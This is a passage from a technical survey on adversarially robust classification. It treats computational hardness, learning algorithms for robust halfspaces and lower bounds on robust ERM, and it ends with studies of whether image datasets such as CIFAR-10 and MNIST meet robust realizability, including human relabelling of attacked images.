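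For linear classifiers, also called halfspaces, the label-based loss requires no search. Let the labels be −1 and +1, and let the classifier predict the sign of the score w·x, the sum of the coordinates of x multiplied by the weights in w. With weights 3 and −4, the input (1, 0.5) has a score of 1. An adversary that may change each coordinate by up to r can lower the score by at most r·(3 + 4), so it can change the prediction once r reaches 1/7. If r instead limits the straight-line distance, the adversary can lower the score by at most 5r, because w has length 5, and it succeeds once r reaches 1/5. Montasser, Goel and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise*, give the general rule. The classifier has a robust error at (x, y) exactly when

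y·(w·x) ≤ r·‖w‖\*

where ‖w‖\* is the most that a perturbation of size 1 can change the score.

For quadratic classifiers, even evaluating the loss at one input can be intractable. Take a network of nodes joined by lines, and ask whether we can divide the nodes into two groups with at least k lines running between the groups. This is the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard, so most computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm solves it. Give each node i a number zᵢ, and let h output 1 if the sum of

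(1 − zᵢzⱼ)/2

over all lines (i, j) is at least k, and 0 otherwise. If x has 0 in every coordinate, the sum at x is half the number of lines. We may take k to be larger than this, because a division that cuts half the lines always exists, so h(x) = 0. Now let the adversary change every coordinate by up to 1. The sum is linear in each coordinate separately, so the adversary can do no better than to set each one to −1 or 1. That divides the nodes into two groups, and the sum counts the lines between them. The adversary can therefore change the prediction exactly when the required division exists. If the true label is 0 everywhere, all three definitions give the same loss at x, and it is equally hard to compute under each of them.

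### Hard problems that satisfy the assumption

Robust realizability does not guarantee efficient learning. Gourdeau and colleagues prove this by turning any class that is hard to learn without an adversary into a robustly realizable problem that is hard to learn with one.

The original class contains functions on n bits, and the adversary can flip up to k bits, where k is at least 1. Each new input repeats every original bit 2k + 1 times and then adds the label as a last bit. With n = 3 and k = 1, the string 101 with label 1 becomes 111 000 111 1. The new target takes the majority in each block, ignores the last bit, and applies the original function to the result.

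An adversary that can flip k bits cannot change the majority in any block of 2k + 1 bits, so the new target is constant on U(x) and its label-based risk is 0. Without an adversary, the problem is trivial because a classifier that copies the last bit is always right. But the adversary can flip that bit on every input, so this classifier's label-based and target-based risks are both 1.

Suppose that an efficient robust learner exists for the new problem. We could then use it to learn the original class:

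1. Convert each labelled training example to the new form. This is possible because we know its label.
2. Run the robust learner on the converted examples to get a classifier h′.
3. To classify a new string, repeat its bits and put 0 in the last place, since its label is unknown.
4. Output the answer that h′ gives.

The last bit may be wrong, but then the string is one flip away from the correct conversion, so the adversary could have produced it. If h′ is robust at the correct conversion, it still labels the string correctly. The original class would therefore be efficiently learnable, which contradicts the assumption that it is hard to learn.

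The argument covers both the label-based and the target-based definition, because the new target never changes its answer within the adversary's reach. It also covers learners with membership queries, provided that the original class is hard to learn with them. (Under prediction change alone there is nothing to prove, as a constant classifier has a risk of 0.)

The difficulty is computational. If the original class contains 2¹⁰⁰⁰ functions, about 70,000 examples are enough for a risk of 1% with 95% confidence, but a learner might have to try most of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ functions to find one that fits them. The difficulty also remains against a stronger adversary. Repetition lets the adversary flip only about one bit in 2n, but Gourdeau and colleagues point out that more efficient error-correcting codes allow a larger share. For n = 100 and k = 10, such a code needs roughly 170 bits, compared with 2,101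 for repetition.

Gourdeau and colleagues took the idea of hiding the label in the input from Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, whose own theorem uses the label-based definition. That theorem applies to statistical query algorithms, which receive only approximate averages over the distribution, not individual examples. Two other papers, one by Bubeck, Lee and colleagues and one by Degwekar and Vaikuntanathan, cover all efficient algorithms but rely on cryptographic assumptions. Gourdeau and colleagues assume only that some class is hard to learn in the ordinary sense. The existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, would imply this, but researchers believe the converse is false, so the assumption is slightly weaker.

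Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020), in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise*, call the problems in the cryptographic papers artificial because nobody would meet such a class in practice. They also cite a more natural case. Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan proved in 2019 that properly learning quadratic classifiers is intractable when the adversary may change every coordinate by a fixed amount, even under robust realizability. Without an adversary, these classifiers can be learned efficiently when some member of the class fits the data.

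### Linear classifiers under robust realizability

Linear classifiers show the effect of robust realizability more clearly, because they are easy to learn when the assumption holds.

In ordinary learning, each example (x, y) requires that y·(w·x) > 0, which is a linear condition on the weights w. Linear programming finds weights that satisfy all the conditions. An adversary adds a condition y·(w·z) > 0 for every z in U(x). There may be infinitely many of these, but the weights that satisfy them still form a convex set, since any average of two solutions is also a solution.

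If the adversary may change each coordinate by up to r, all the conditions from one example collapse into

y·(w·x) > r·(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

A linear program can handle the absolute values with one extra variable per weight. For 10,000 images with 3,072 coordinates each, the program has 6,144 variables and about 16,000 conditions, which ordinary software can handle easily.

For other perturbation sets, Montasser and colleagues use the ellipsoid method. It starts with an ellipsoid in the space of weights that is large enough to contain a solution, and tests the weights w at its centre. If w has a robust error, some z in U(x) violates its condition. All solutions then lie on one side of a plane through w, so the method encloses that half of the ellipsoid in a smaller one and repeats the test. It takes on the order of n²b tests, where b is the number of bits needed to write down the numbers involved.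 An attack that finds a robust error whenever a linear classifier has one is therefore enough to train a robust linear classifier.

To build such an attack, Montasser and colleagues need a separation routine for the perturbation sets. Given x and z, the routine either confirms that z belongs to U(x) or returns a plane that separates z from all of U(x). The sets do not have to be convex. If a linear classifier is right at two points, it is right everywhere on the line between them, so filling in the gaps in U(x) does not change which linear classifiers are right on the whole set. The theorem could therefore cover rotations and shifts of an image, if someone can write a routine for the filled-in set.

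Montasser and colleagues also prove that the requirement is close to necessary. Suppose we can evaluate the label-based loss of any linear classifier at x and want to know whether a point z belongs to a convex U(x). We search for a classifier that outputs +1 on all of U(x) and −1 at z. If we find one, its boundary separates z from U(x). If none exists, z lies in U(x) or very close to it. An efficient way to evaluate the loss therefore gives us an approximate separation routine.

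All of this works only if the linear program has a solution. A single mislabelled example can leave it with none, and nothing in the output identifies which example to drop. If ten of 1,000 examples are mislabelled, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten to try.

### Labels flipped at random

Random label noise need not make robust learning computationally intractable. Montasser and colleagues assume that some linear classifier is robust at radius r on the true labels, and that noise then flips each label independently with probability ν below 1/2. Robust realizability then fails for the recorded labels but holds for the true ones.

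Dropping bad examples is unnecessary in this case. The algorithm scales w so that ‖w‖\* is at most 1 and minimizes the average of a convex penalty on the margin s = y·(w·x):

- (1 − λ)·(1 − s/r) if s ≤ r
- λ·(1 − s/r) if s > r

With λ = 0 this is the hinge loss, the penalty from the TRADES example, rescaled so that it is zero once the margin reaches r. When labels are randomly noisy, minimising this loss can favour a classifier that is unsure about an input over one that is confidently right. For example, take ν = 0.1 and an input that the classifier places on the correct side with ten times the required margin. With probability 0.9 the penalty is 0, but with probability 0.1 the recorded label is wrong and the penalty is 11, so the average is 1.1. An input exactly on the boundary has an average penalty of only 1.

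Setting λ to the noise rate removes the problem. The average penalty is then 0.18 at every margin of r or more and 0.9 on the boundary. The algorithm uses a λ slightly above ν and finds the minimum efficiently because the penalty is convex.

The resulting classifier has a label-based risk of at most ν + ε at radius r/2. Montasser and colleagues say that any constant below 1 can replace the factor 1/2. The classifier's risk on the true labels is at most ε/(1 − 2ν), because every input on which it is not robustly right adds at least 1 − 2ν to its risk on the noisy labels. For ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, this is 1.25%. The algorithm comes close to solving the clean, robustly realizable problem from noisy data. The theorem covers ℓ1, ℓ2, maximum-norm and all other ℓp perturbations.

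### Linear classifiers in the agnostic setting

In the agnostic setting, the bad examples may follow any pattern, including one chosen to mislead the learner. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that known results rule out an efficient learner that always comes within ε of R\*, the lowest label-based risk of any linear classifier at radius r. They relax the goal by allowing the learner's risk to be slightly above R\*, say 1.1·R\* + ε, and by giving the adversary it faces a slightly smaller radius, say 0.9r. The inputs are scaled to have size at most 1.

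Their algorithm uses an online learner that makes at most M mistakes on any robustly realizable stream, counting a robust error at radius 0.9r as a mistake. It keeps a collection of examples, empty at first, and repeats these steps:

1. Run the online learner on the collection to get a classifier.
2. List the training examples on which this classifier has a robust error at radius 0.9r.
3. Stop and output the classifier if the list is empty, and otherwise with probability 1/2.
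4. If the algorithm has not stopped, pick a random example from the list and add it to the collection.

Picking an example that the best linear classifier also gets wrong would mislead the online learner. But if the current classifier makes more than 1.1 times as many errors as the best one, the list has at least one good example, which the best classifier gets right, for every ten bad ones. Each round then picks a good example and doesn't stop too early with probability at least 1/40. M + 1 good picks would exceed the online learner's mistake bound, so the algorithm must have found a good classifier by then. A single attempt may have a chance of only 1 in 40^(M+1) of succeeding, so the algorithm makes about 40^(M+1) attempts and keeps the best result. That is about 100 million attempts if M is 4, and about 4 × 10¹⁷ if M is 10.

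When R\* = 0, the best classifier has no errors, and every example on the list is a good one. A single attempt that continues until the list is empty therefore succeeds after at most M additions. The exponential computation comes entirely from guessing which examples the best classifier gets wrong.

M is on the order of 1/r² for straight-line distance and (log n)/r² for the maximum norm, which limits the change to each coordinate. Because the logarithm appears in an exponent, the running time under the maximum norm grows as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to 1/r². The table shows the main factor in the running time for n = 1,000, ignoring constants that are large in practice.

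| Radius r | Robustly realizable | Agnostic, straight-line distance | Agnostic, maximum norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 16 | 10¹² |
| 0.2 | 25 | 3 × 10⁷ | 10⁷⁵ |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10³⁰ | 10³⁰⁰ |

(The first column of costs is 1/r². For the maximum norm it would be larger by a factor of log n.)

### Why the maximum norm is harder

For straight-line distance, the learner can restrict its search to a few directions. In *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin*, Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2019) observe that if the best weights give most inputs a score of at least r, those weights must point partly along the directions in which the inputs vary most. About 1/r² such directions are enough, however many coordinates the inputs have. Their algorithm tries a grid of weights in this small space, then repeats the search on the examples that are still misclassified.

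Under the maximum norm, the difficulty is choosing the right coordinates. Suppose the weights are 1/k on k coordinates and 0 on the rest, and the input coordinates are random signs. The score is typically about 1/√k, so a margin of r allows weights spread over about 1/r² coordinates. There are roughly n^(1/r²) ways to choose these coordinates, up to a factor that depends only on r.

Diakonikolas and colleagues (2020) prove that no proper learner can do much better than try them all. They encode a puzzle of choosing a label for each of k items to satisfy a list of constraints. Each weight represents giving one label to one item. In a simplified version of their construction, the weights add up in groups if the chosen labels satisfy every constraint, but stay separate if the labels satisfy almost none. With k = 100 and groups of four, this gives 25 numbers of 0.04 in the first case and 100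 numbers of 0.01 in the second. When added with random signs, they typically sum to about 0.2 and 0.1 respectively. A learner that finds a classifier with the larger margin has in effect solved the puzzle.

The theorem assumes the Gap Exponential Time Hypothesis, roughly the claim that no subexponential-time algorithm can distinguish a satisfiable logical formula from one in which every assignment violates at least a fixed share of the clauses. Under this hypothesis, the exponent of n must grow in proportion to 1/r², even if the learner's risk may be 1.5 times the lowest risk. The proof works for any factor below 2, but only if the reduction in radius is small. For straight-line distance, the 2019 paper has a similar lower bound, nearly exponential in 1/r², which holds for any constant factor and even if the learner only has to achieve a low standard risk.

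In the straight-line case, allowing the learner up to α times the lowest risk reduces the exponent in the 2019 paper from about 1/r² to about 1/(αr)², up to logarithmic factors. For r = 0.1 and α = 5, the exponent falls from 100 to 4. But this guarantee is useful only if the lowest risk, R\*, is small. With α = 5 and R\* at 19%, as in the noisy interval, it would allow a risk of 95%.

These lower bounds apply only to proper learners. Diakonikolas and colleagues list improper learners that need time exponential in 1/r instead of 1/r², but these learners also need exponentially many examples and guarantee only a low standard risk. The 2020 paper improved the dependence on the permitted error. For a risk within 1% of the lowest, it reduced the exponent for straight-line distance from about 100/r² to about 7/r², ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. It left open whether improper learners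 could be much faster and whether assumptions about the distribution would help.

### How often a learner must call robust ERM

Learning a class robustly can take a lot of computation even when robust ERM is efficient, because a single robust minimizer can fail to generalize. Montasser's bagging algorithm calls robust ERM on the order of d\* + log(1/δ) times, where d\* is the dual VC dimension. Unlike the calls in boosting, these do not depend on one another's results, so they can run in parallel. But d\* can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1, where d is the VC dimension, and in practice each call would require adversarially training another network.

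Montasser proves that some problems require this many calls even under robust realizability. For every d and every sample size m, there is a collection of classes with VC dimension d such that any learner making at most 2^(d+1) − 2 calls has robust risk above 1/5, with probability at least 1/3, for at least one class in the collection and one robustly realizable distribution. For d = 10, this rules out learners that make up to 2,046 calls. The hard classes may depend on m. In ordinary learning, by contrast, a majority vote of three minimizers achieves the best possible rate.

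The case d = 1 shows why two calls are not enough. Suppose that a learner has made two calls and received f₁ and f₂, neither of which is the target. The class contains a great many other classifiers, including f₃. The adversary can choose between two points whose correct labels are opposite:

| Point | Correct label | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| z′ | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

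The classifiers f₁ and f₂ each assign the same label to z and z′. No rule for combining their labels can distinguish the two points, so an improper learner does no better than a proper one. The majority vote of f₁, f₂ and f₃ is correct at both points.

The construction for larger d follows the same pattern. At most 2^d − 1 classifiers are wrong at any point the adversary can use. If the learner has 2^(d+1) − 2 classifiers, the adversary can make half of them wrong at z and the other half wrong at z′, and each classifier again gives the same answer at both points. With one more classifier, the majority is correct at every point the adversary can use.

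More examples do not help, because the class is so large that many classifiers besides the target fit any sample of size m. Montasser places many copies of the points in the input space and shuffles their names independently in each copy, so that the learner cannot recognize the points directly. A test input almost always comes from a copy that the learner has not seen.

The lower bound therefore concerns learners that access the class only through the classifiers that robust ERM returns. A learner designed for linear classifiers can use their structure, and for ordinary balls of a fixed radius a single call is enough. Montasser also notes that d\* is at most polynomial in d for feed-forward networks with threshold units, so bagging needs far fewer calls for these networks than in the worst case.

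## Whether image data satisfy the assumption

Robust realizability fails if the adversary can often turn two differently labelled images into the same image. An adversary that can change each pixel by up to r can do this when they differ by at most 2r in every pixel, so a program can search a dataset for such pairs. Only people can check truth proximity, the further assumption that small changes preserve the true label.

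### Distances between differently labelled images

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far each image in four datasets is from the nearest training image with a different label. The distance is the largest difference in any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the datasets, Restricted ImageNet, covers a subset of ImageNet's categories.

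| Dataset | Usual radius r | 2r | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from test to training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

After Yang and colleagues set aside a few training images, every distance was greater than 2r. One SVHN picture appears twice, labelled once as 1 and once as 5, and three Restricted ImageNet pictures appear once as a cat and once as a dog. Such pairs make a perfect score impossible, but in SVHN removing three of the 73,257 images was enough.

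Yang and colleagues also prove that a robust classifier exists whenever the classes themselves are at least 2r apart. This classifier assigns each image to the nearest class, and changing an image by at most r cannot bring it closer to another class than to its own. They conclude that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict in image classification.

### Why separated samples are weak evidence

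The proof is about the whole distribution, but the measurements cover only a sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that close pairs must at least be rare, since they found none in the test sets.

That argument works in one dimension. If 1,000 inputs are spread at random over the unit interval and the boundary is at 0.5, the closest two with different labels are typically about 0.002 apart, so the problem shows up in the sample. It may not show up when inputs have thousands of coordinates. On Tsipras and colleagues' distribution with 10,000 weak coordinates, every classifier has a label-based risk of at least 5%. But two random inputs almost always differ by a large amount in at least one coordinate, so among 60,000 examples the closest pair with different labels would be more than 4 apart, compared with a 2r of 0.12. This distribution would pass the test by a wider margin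 than any of the four image datasets.

A control experiment by Yang and colleagues points the same way. They gave the images random labels to check that real classes are farther apart than arbitrary groups of images. The smallest distance within the training set fell from 0.212 to 0.125 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.737 to 0.231 on MNIST, but both values are still above 2r. No classifier can predict random labels on new images, even without an adversary, yet these two datasets would still count as separated. (SVHN and Restricted ImageNet would not.)

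The optimal-transport bound on label-based risk has the same weakness when researchers estimate it by pairing images from a sample. *It Is All About Data*, a 2023 survey, reports that such estimates for MNIST and CIFAR-10 are lower than the error of the best defences.

Even if the distribution is separated, the learner's class H may not contain the robust classifier from the proof. That classifier also measures distances to the complete set of images in each class, which nobody has. To show that networks can be robust on these images, Yang and colleagues trained some on the test sets themselves. The CIFAR-10 network withstood attack on 99.99% of the test images. This shows that a network of ordinary size can correctly classify 10,000 chosen images throughout their perturbation sets, but the network may have memorized those images.

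With ordinary adversarial training, a network of the same design withstood attack on about 93% of the training images and 44% of the test images. Yang and colleagues attribute the shortfall to poor generalization. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, raised the figure for TRADES from 48.58% to 52.32%. These scores are now far out of date, but the gap between training and test images fits Schmidt and colleagues' finding that robust learning can need many more examples than ordinary learning. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) adds that even when separation keeps other classes at a distance from an image, the nearest image may still belong to one of them, in which case a nearest-neighbour rule mislabels it.

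### Small changes that turn one digit into another

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested whether allowed changes can alter the true label. For each of 100 MNIST test digits, a program shifted and rotated training digits of other classes, picked the one closest to the test digit, and altered the test digit to resemble it. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw it agreed on a new label.

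| Largest change per pixel | Success, by program | Success, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Another version of the program could change a few pixels by any amount. It succeeded on 55% of digits, where it changed an average of about 26 of the 784 pixels. People agreed unanimously on the labels for 98 out of 100 unaltered digits.

At a radius of 0.3, the MNIST training set is still separated, because the smallest distance between images with different labels is 0.737, which is more than twice the radius. Some classifier therefore has no label-based error on these images, but it has to call some altered digits 3 when people see a 5. Robust realizability may hold here, but truth proximity fails. Tramèr and colleagues explain that MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so the dataset may never contain anything like the altered ones. A network can then rely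 on patterns that are robust but irrelevant. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to predict an 8 in MNIST and withstands changes of 0.4 per pixel, although it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

Suppose a network correctly labels an image of a 3, and someone then alters the image so that people see a 5. The network's label for the altered image is scored under each definition as follows.

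| Answer on the altered image | Prediction change | Label-based | Target-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No error | No error | Error |
| 5 | Error | Error | No error |
| 8 | Error | Error | Error |

(Suggala and colleagues' definition, which ignores changes that alter the true label, counts none of these as adversarial.)

Tramèr and colleagues tested a network proven to classify at least 87% of MNIST test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the program's 100 altered digits, the network's answers matched the original labels 96% of the time, but matched the labels people gave the altered digits only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, its answers matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it uses the label-based definition of an adversarial example.

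Robust training made this problem worse. On the digits that people had relabelled at a radius of 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with the new labels 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained for that radius never agreed with them. These percentages come from a few dozen digits at most. Even networks trained to withstand changes below 0.1 did worse on the altered digits than an ordinary network. Training on shifted and rotated digits helped, but networks trained for large radii still did worse than the ordinary one.

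The experiment does not show that changes of 0.1 per pixel, the MNIST radius in Yang and colleagues' table, can alter a digit's label. The examples that Tramèr and colleagues cite for photographs also use larger radii than the standard ones. Changes of 25/255 per pixel can reliably mislead people on CIFAR-10, where the usual limit is 8/255. On ImageNet, where the usual limit is 4/255, a change of 16/255 can make a cat look like a print on a shower curtain.

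### People relabelling attacked photographs

Evidence at the standard CIFAR-10 radius, a change of up to 8/255 per pixel, came four years later. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained the most robust CIFAR-10 network at the time. It classified 93.68% of the 10,000 test images correctly, and 73.71% when AutoAttack could alter them within that radius. Three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong and marked their confidence as high or low. GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, labelled them as well. The three people then labelled the unaltered versions.

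On average, people gave the original label to about 64% of the attacked images, and GPT-4 gave it to 44%. Bartoldson and colleagues called an image valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were not. For about 280 of the invalid images (39%), most of the people made the same mistake as the network. One attacked image of a horse, for example, looks like a dog. The other invalid images don't clearly show anything.

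If an image of a horse is changed to look like a dog and the network classifies it as a dog, the label-based definition counts an error. The prediction-change definition does too, provided the network classified the original image as a horse. But if people's judgement is the target, "dog" is correct. A classifier that always agreed with the majority of these labellers would therefore have a label-based risk of at least 2.8% on the CIFAR-10 test set, so small changes do not always preserve the true label, even at the standard radius.

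The target-based definition does not clearly apply to a picture that shows nothing recognizable, because c(z) is undefined. Tramèr and colleagues label such inputs "garbage" and leave them out of their count. If these inputs were included, every classifier that must choose one of the ten classes would be wrong on them, so none could have a target-based risk of 0.

The 1,902 valid images are mistakes under both the label-based and the target-based definition, so the network's target-based accuracy is at most 81%. It could be much lower, because the labellers saw only images on which the network had failed. Nobody searched for changes that would make a horse look like a dog while the network still output "horse", the kind of change Tramèr and colleagues made to digits.

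The study was small, and its labellers were colleagues who knew the dataset. The attack also did not cause all of the confusion. People's accuracy was about 25% higher on the unaltered versions than on the attacked ones, which means that they still mislabelled more than one in ten of the unaltered versions. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and the 2,629 images were probably harder than average to label even before the attack.

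### Wrong labels in the test sets

An image can also have a wrong label from the start. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used an algorithm to find suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets and had people check them. It estimates that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels in a test set are wrong. As in the noisy interval, wrong labels can add to the label-based risk but not to the other two risks.

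We can't infer much about any one dataset from the average, but the accuracy of ordinary classifiers gives a limit for each. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models with models trained without an adversary. The best models trained without an adversary match the recorded label on 99.50% of test images in CIFAR-10, 96.08% in CIFAR-100 and 91.00% in ImageNet. Wrong labels that these models fail to reproduce therefore make up at most 0.5%, 3.9% and 9% of the three test sets. A wrong label that a classifier does reproduce follows some pattern in the images, so it need not prevent robust realizability.

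On CIFAR-10, label errors can therefore account for very little of the error under attack. They could matter more on ImageNet, although many of the best classifier's errors there may be real mistakes rather than the result of wrong labels.

### Current accuracy and the remaining error

Bunzel's figures, published in July 2026, come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack. The most robust models on it have these accuracies:

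| Benchmark | Largest change | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 in straight-line distance | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per pixel | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per pixel | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so unlisted models may do better. The leading CIFAR-10 entry in the first row is a modified network of the same design as Bartoldson and colleagues' network. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks their original network first, but the two scores differ by less than two points.

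In the first row, the model fails on 24.7% of attacked images. It mislabels 6.4% without an attack, and the attack adds the other 18.3 points. If the attack produces as many invalid images against this model as it did against Bartoldson and colleagues' network, invalid images account for 7.3 points of the error. Label errors add at most 0.5. A more generous estimate replaces the 7.3 points with the average person's error on the attacked images, which was 9.5% of the test set. On either estimate, changed or wrong labels explain between about 30% and 40% of the model's error under attack. Most of the remaining error, which is at least 14 points, comes from images that people can still recognize.

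At this radius, the choice of definition therefore affects a substantial minority of the measured errors. No comparable estimate exists for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, where the models fail on 55% and 38% of attacked images. Bartoldson and colleagues say the effect of invalid images on other benchmarks needs further study.

The lower accuracy of robust models on unaltered images is harder to interpret. Under robust realizability, a learner with enough data and computing power could be accurate on both unaltered and altered images. Bunzel finds that robust models trail ordinary ones of the same architecture on unaltered images by an average of 4 to 14 points, depending on the benchmark. This could mean that the assumption fails, or that the networks had too little data or were poorly trained. Yang and colleagues' results favour the second explanation, at least for the networks of 2020.

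Invalid images are likely to make up a larger share of the error as networks improve. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on up to 100 million artificial images. Extrapolating from the results, they predict that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, however much computation and data the training uses. They estimate human accuracy at a similar 90.46%, assuming that people would correctly label every attacked image the network got right. The agreement may be partly luck, because a second curve fitted to their training runs gives a limit of about 87% if we convert loss to accuracy in the same way. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors current in 2024. If a network did reach it, most of its remaining label-based error would come from images whose original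 label no longer fits.
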